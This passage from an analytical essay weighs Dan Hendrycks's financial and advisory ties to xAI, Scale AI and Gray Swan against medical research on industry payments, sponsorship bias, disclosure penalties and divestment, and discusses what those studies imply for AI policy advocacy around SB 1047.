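But a meal also gives a sales representative half an hour with the doctor, and the conversation may influence prescribing more than the food does. Eisenberg and colleagues (2020) came closest to separating the two effects by comparing the rules at US academic medical centers, as reported in the 2026 review *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*. Prescribing of the brand-name opioids that companies were actively marketing fell by 6.3% at centers that required disclosure and by 11% at centers that barred sales representatives, though the second estimate is less certain. Centers that combined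 both rules with limits on gifts and on speaking and consulting fees cut their total opioid prescribing by 8.8%, compared with 2.5% for disclosure alone.

If contact matters more than money, token pay removes the less important part of the tie. Hendrycks could have taken no money from xAI and still come to see safety problems as its staff did. The comparison with doctors has limits, because drug representatives are paid to change doctors' minds, while Hendrycks went to xAI to change the company's approach. Doctors also choose between similar drugs many times a week, often quickly, so a slight preference affects their total prescriptions. A public position on a bill is a single decision that takes months and attracts criticism. The influence on him was probably weaker than on the doctors, but no study can show by how much.

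### Company money and research findings

Hendrycks's ties also involved research, since CAIS built tests for AI models with Scale AI. The largest body of evidence on company-funded research again comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. The current version, from 2017, covers papers published up to 2015. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers examined more than 8,000 trials in total.

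Studies with company sponsors were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate for the first result and low for the second. They could say little about side effects because only four papers had usable data on them.

The company-sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. So a reader checking the methods in the usual way would not have found the source of the difference. Sponsors may get good results by choosing a weak competing drug for comparison, or by paying only for trials they expect to succeed. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often than other studies' conclusions did.

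A drug company pays for a trial of its own product, but Scale had no leading model of its own in the tests it built with CAIS. It therefore had more reason to care which subjects the tests covered than which model scored highest. Checking the questions for errors will not show what other exams CAIS might have written with a different partner.

The gap between results and conclusions is more relevant to Hendrycks's defense of xAI over Grok 4. His readers had a reassuring summary from someone with ties to the company, but no results to compare it with.

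Recent studies of technology research mostly examine how much attention papers get and which topics researchers choose. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. These patterns could mean that companies have undue influence, or that they fund the best people and give them the most computing power. Citation counts can't show whether the findings favored the companies.

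*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) comes closer to that question, although it is not about AI. Half of the top-journal papers it examined had disclosable ties to industry, and most of those papers did not disclose them. Research with such ties was less likely to study the effects of a platform's overall design. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains how this can happen without dishonesty. A company can fund scientists who already work on questions it finds convenient, and their careers then advance faster than their colleagues'.

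*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that AI researchers also depend on companies for data and computing power. CAIS's free computing cluster reduces that dependence for the researchers who use it, but gives them a reason to stay on good terms with CAIS.

AI experts also don't reliably disclose their interests when they write about policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a 2024 article on how to regulate AI had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI start-ups. Hendrycks's disclosures about xAI were better, and even his late disclosure about Gray Swan gave readers more information than those five authors did.

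### The case against strict rules

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who writes for the New England Journal of Medicine, made the best-known case for relaxing conflict-of-interest rules in medicine in three articles there in 2015. She argued that doctors and companies need each other to develop treatments, and that strict rules keep some of the most knowledgeable people from giving advice. She thought critics had become so suspicious of money that they dismissed work because of who paid for it, without asking whether it was right. Money is also only one source of bias, and the evidence that payments change prescribing was much stronger than the evidence that they harm patients.

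Three former editors of the same journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied in the BMJ. They pointed out that judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, and that people expect journalists not to write about companies they have a stake in. This is because outsiders usually can't tell afterwards whether the interest affected the work, which is also true for readers of a medical journal.

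Rosenbaum was right that suspicion does harm. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure damaged trust even though the advice deserved it, which Sah and Feiler call a "disclosure penalty". In some of the arguments over SB 1047, opponents similarly discussed Hendrycks's shares instead of whether the bill's tests would prevent a disaster.

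The loss of expertise is a serious worry in AI safety too, since so few people can do the work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors followed the conflict rules of the think tank RAND, shows one way to keep experts involved. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers. The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including standards for red-teaming and auditing, and states that the company's researchers helped design the study. Gorrell accused Hendrycks of concealing almost exactly this kind of interest, but here the authors disclose it alongside their recommendations.

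Such a statement is much more useful than a bare list of employers, because readers then know which proposals to check with someone else. Cain's results suggest that many readers will still not discount those proposals enough.

Rosenbaum's objection applies mainly to bans and much less to divestment. Hendrycks gave up his shares and kept campaigning for SB 1047, so California lost none of his expertise. A general rule requiring divestment might still discourage some founders from advocacy, particularly if their shares were worth more than his.

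### Giving up a stake and continuing to advise

No experiment appears to have tested divestment directly, but the coin game offers a hint. Advisers earned a bonus for accurate private estimates, yet those with a conflict gave estimates more than $1 higher than the others did. The difference was too small to rule out chance, but Cain suggests that some of them may have partly convinced themselves that the jars were worth more. If so, giving up the incentive later will not automatically change their beliefs. Researchers could test this by paying advisers for high guesses in the first few rounds and for accurate ones afterwards, then measuring how quickly their advice improved.

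Hendrycks warned about AI disasters before Gray Swan was publicly known, so his shares are unlikely to explain that belief. They could more easily have affected narrower opinions, such as how much automated red-teaming can prove or whether the law should require it. His continued support for SB 1047 after he divested does not rule out such a bias, which might have remained after he gave up the shares.

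Giving up a stake under pressure is also a weaker sign of character than refusing one. In *Nothing to Declare*, advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave nearly accurate advice on average, perhaps partly because honest people were more likely to turn it down. Hendrycks says he refused a stake in xAI, but he did not refuse one in Gray Swan.

Hendrycks then stayed on as an unpaid adviser to Gray Swan. The opioid study suggests that cutting off contact can do more to protect judgement than disclosing it, and this arrangement removed the money but kept the contact. Recusal would have dealt with some of the remaining conflict. Hendrycks could have let colleagues at CAIS comment on Gray Swan's products or recommend testing companies, and still have spoken about AI risk in general.
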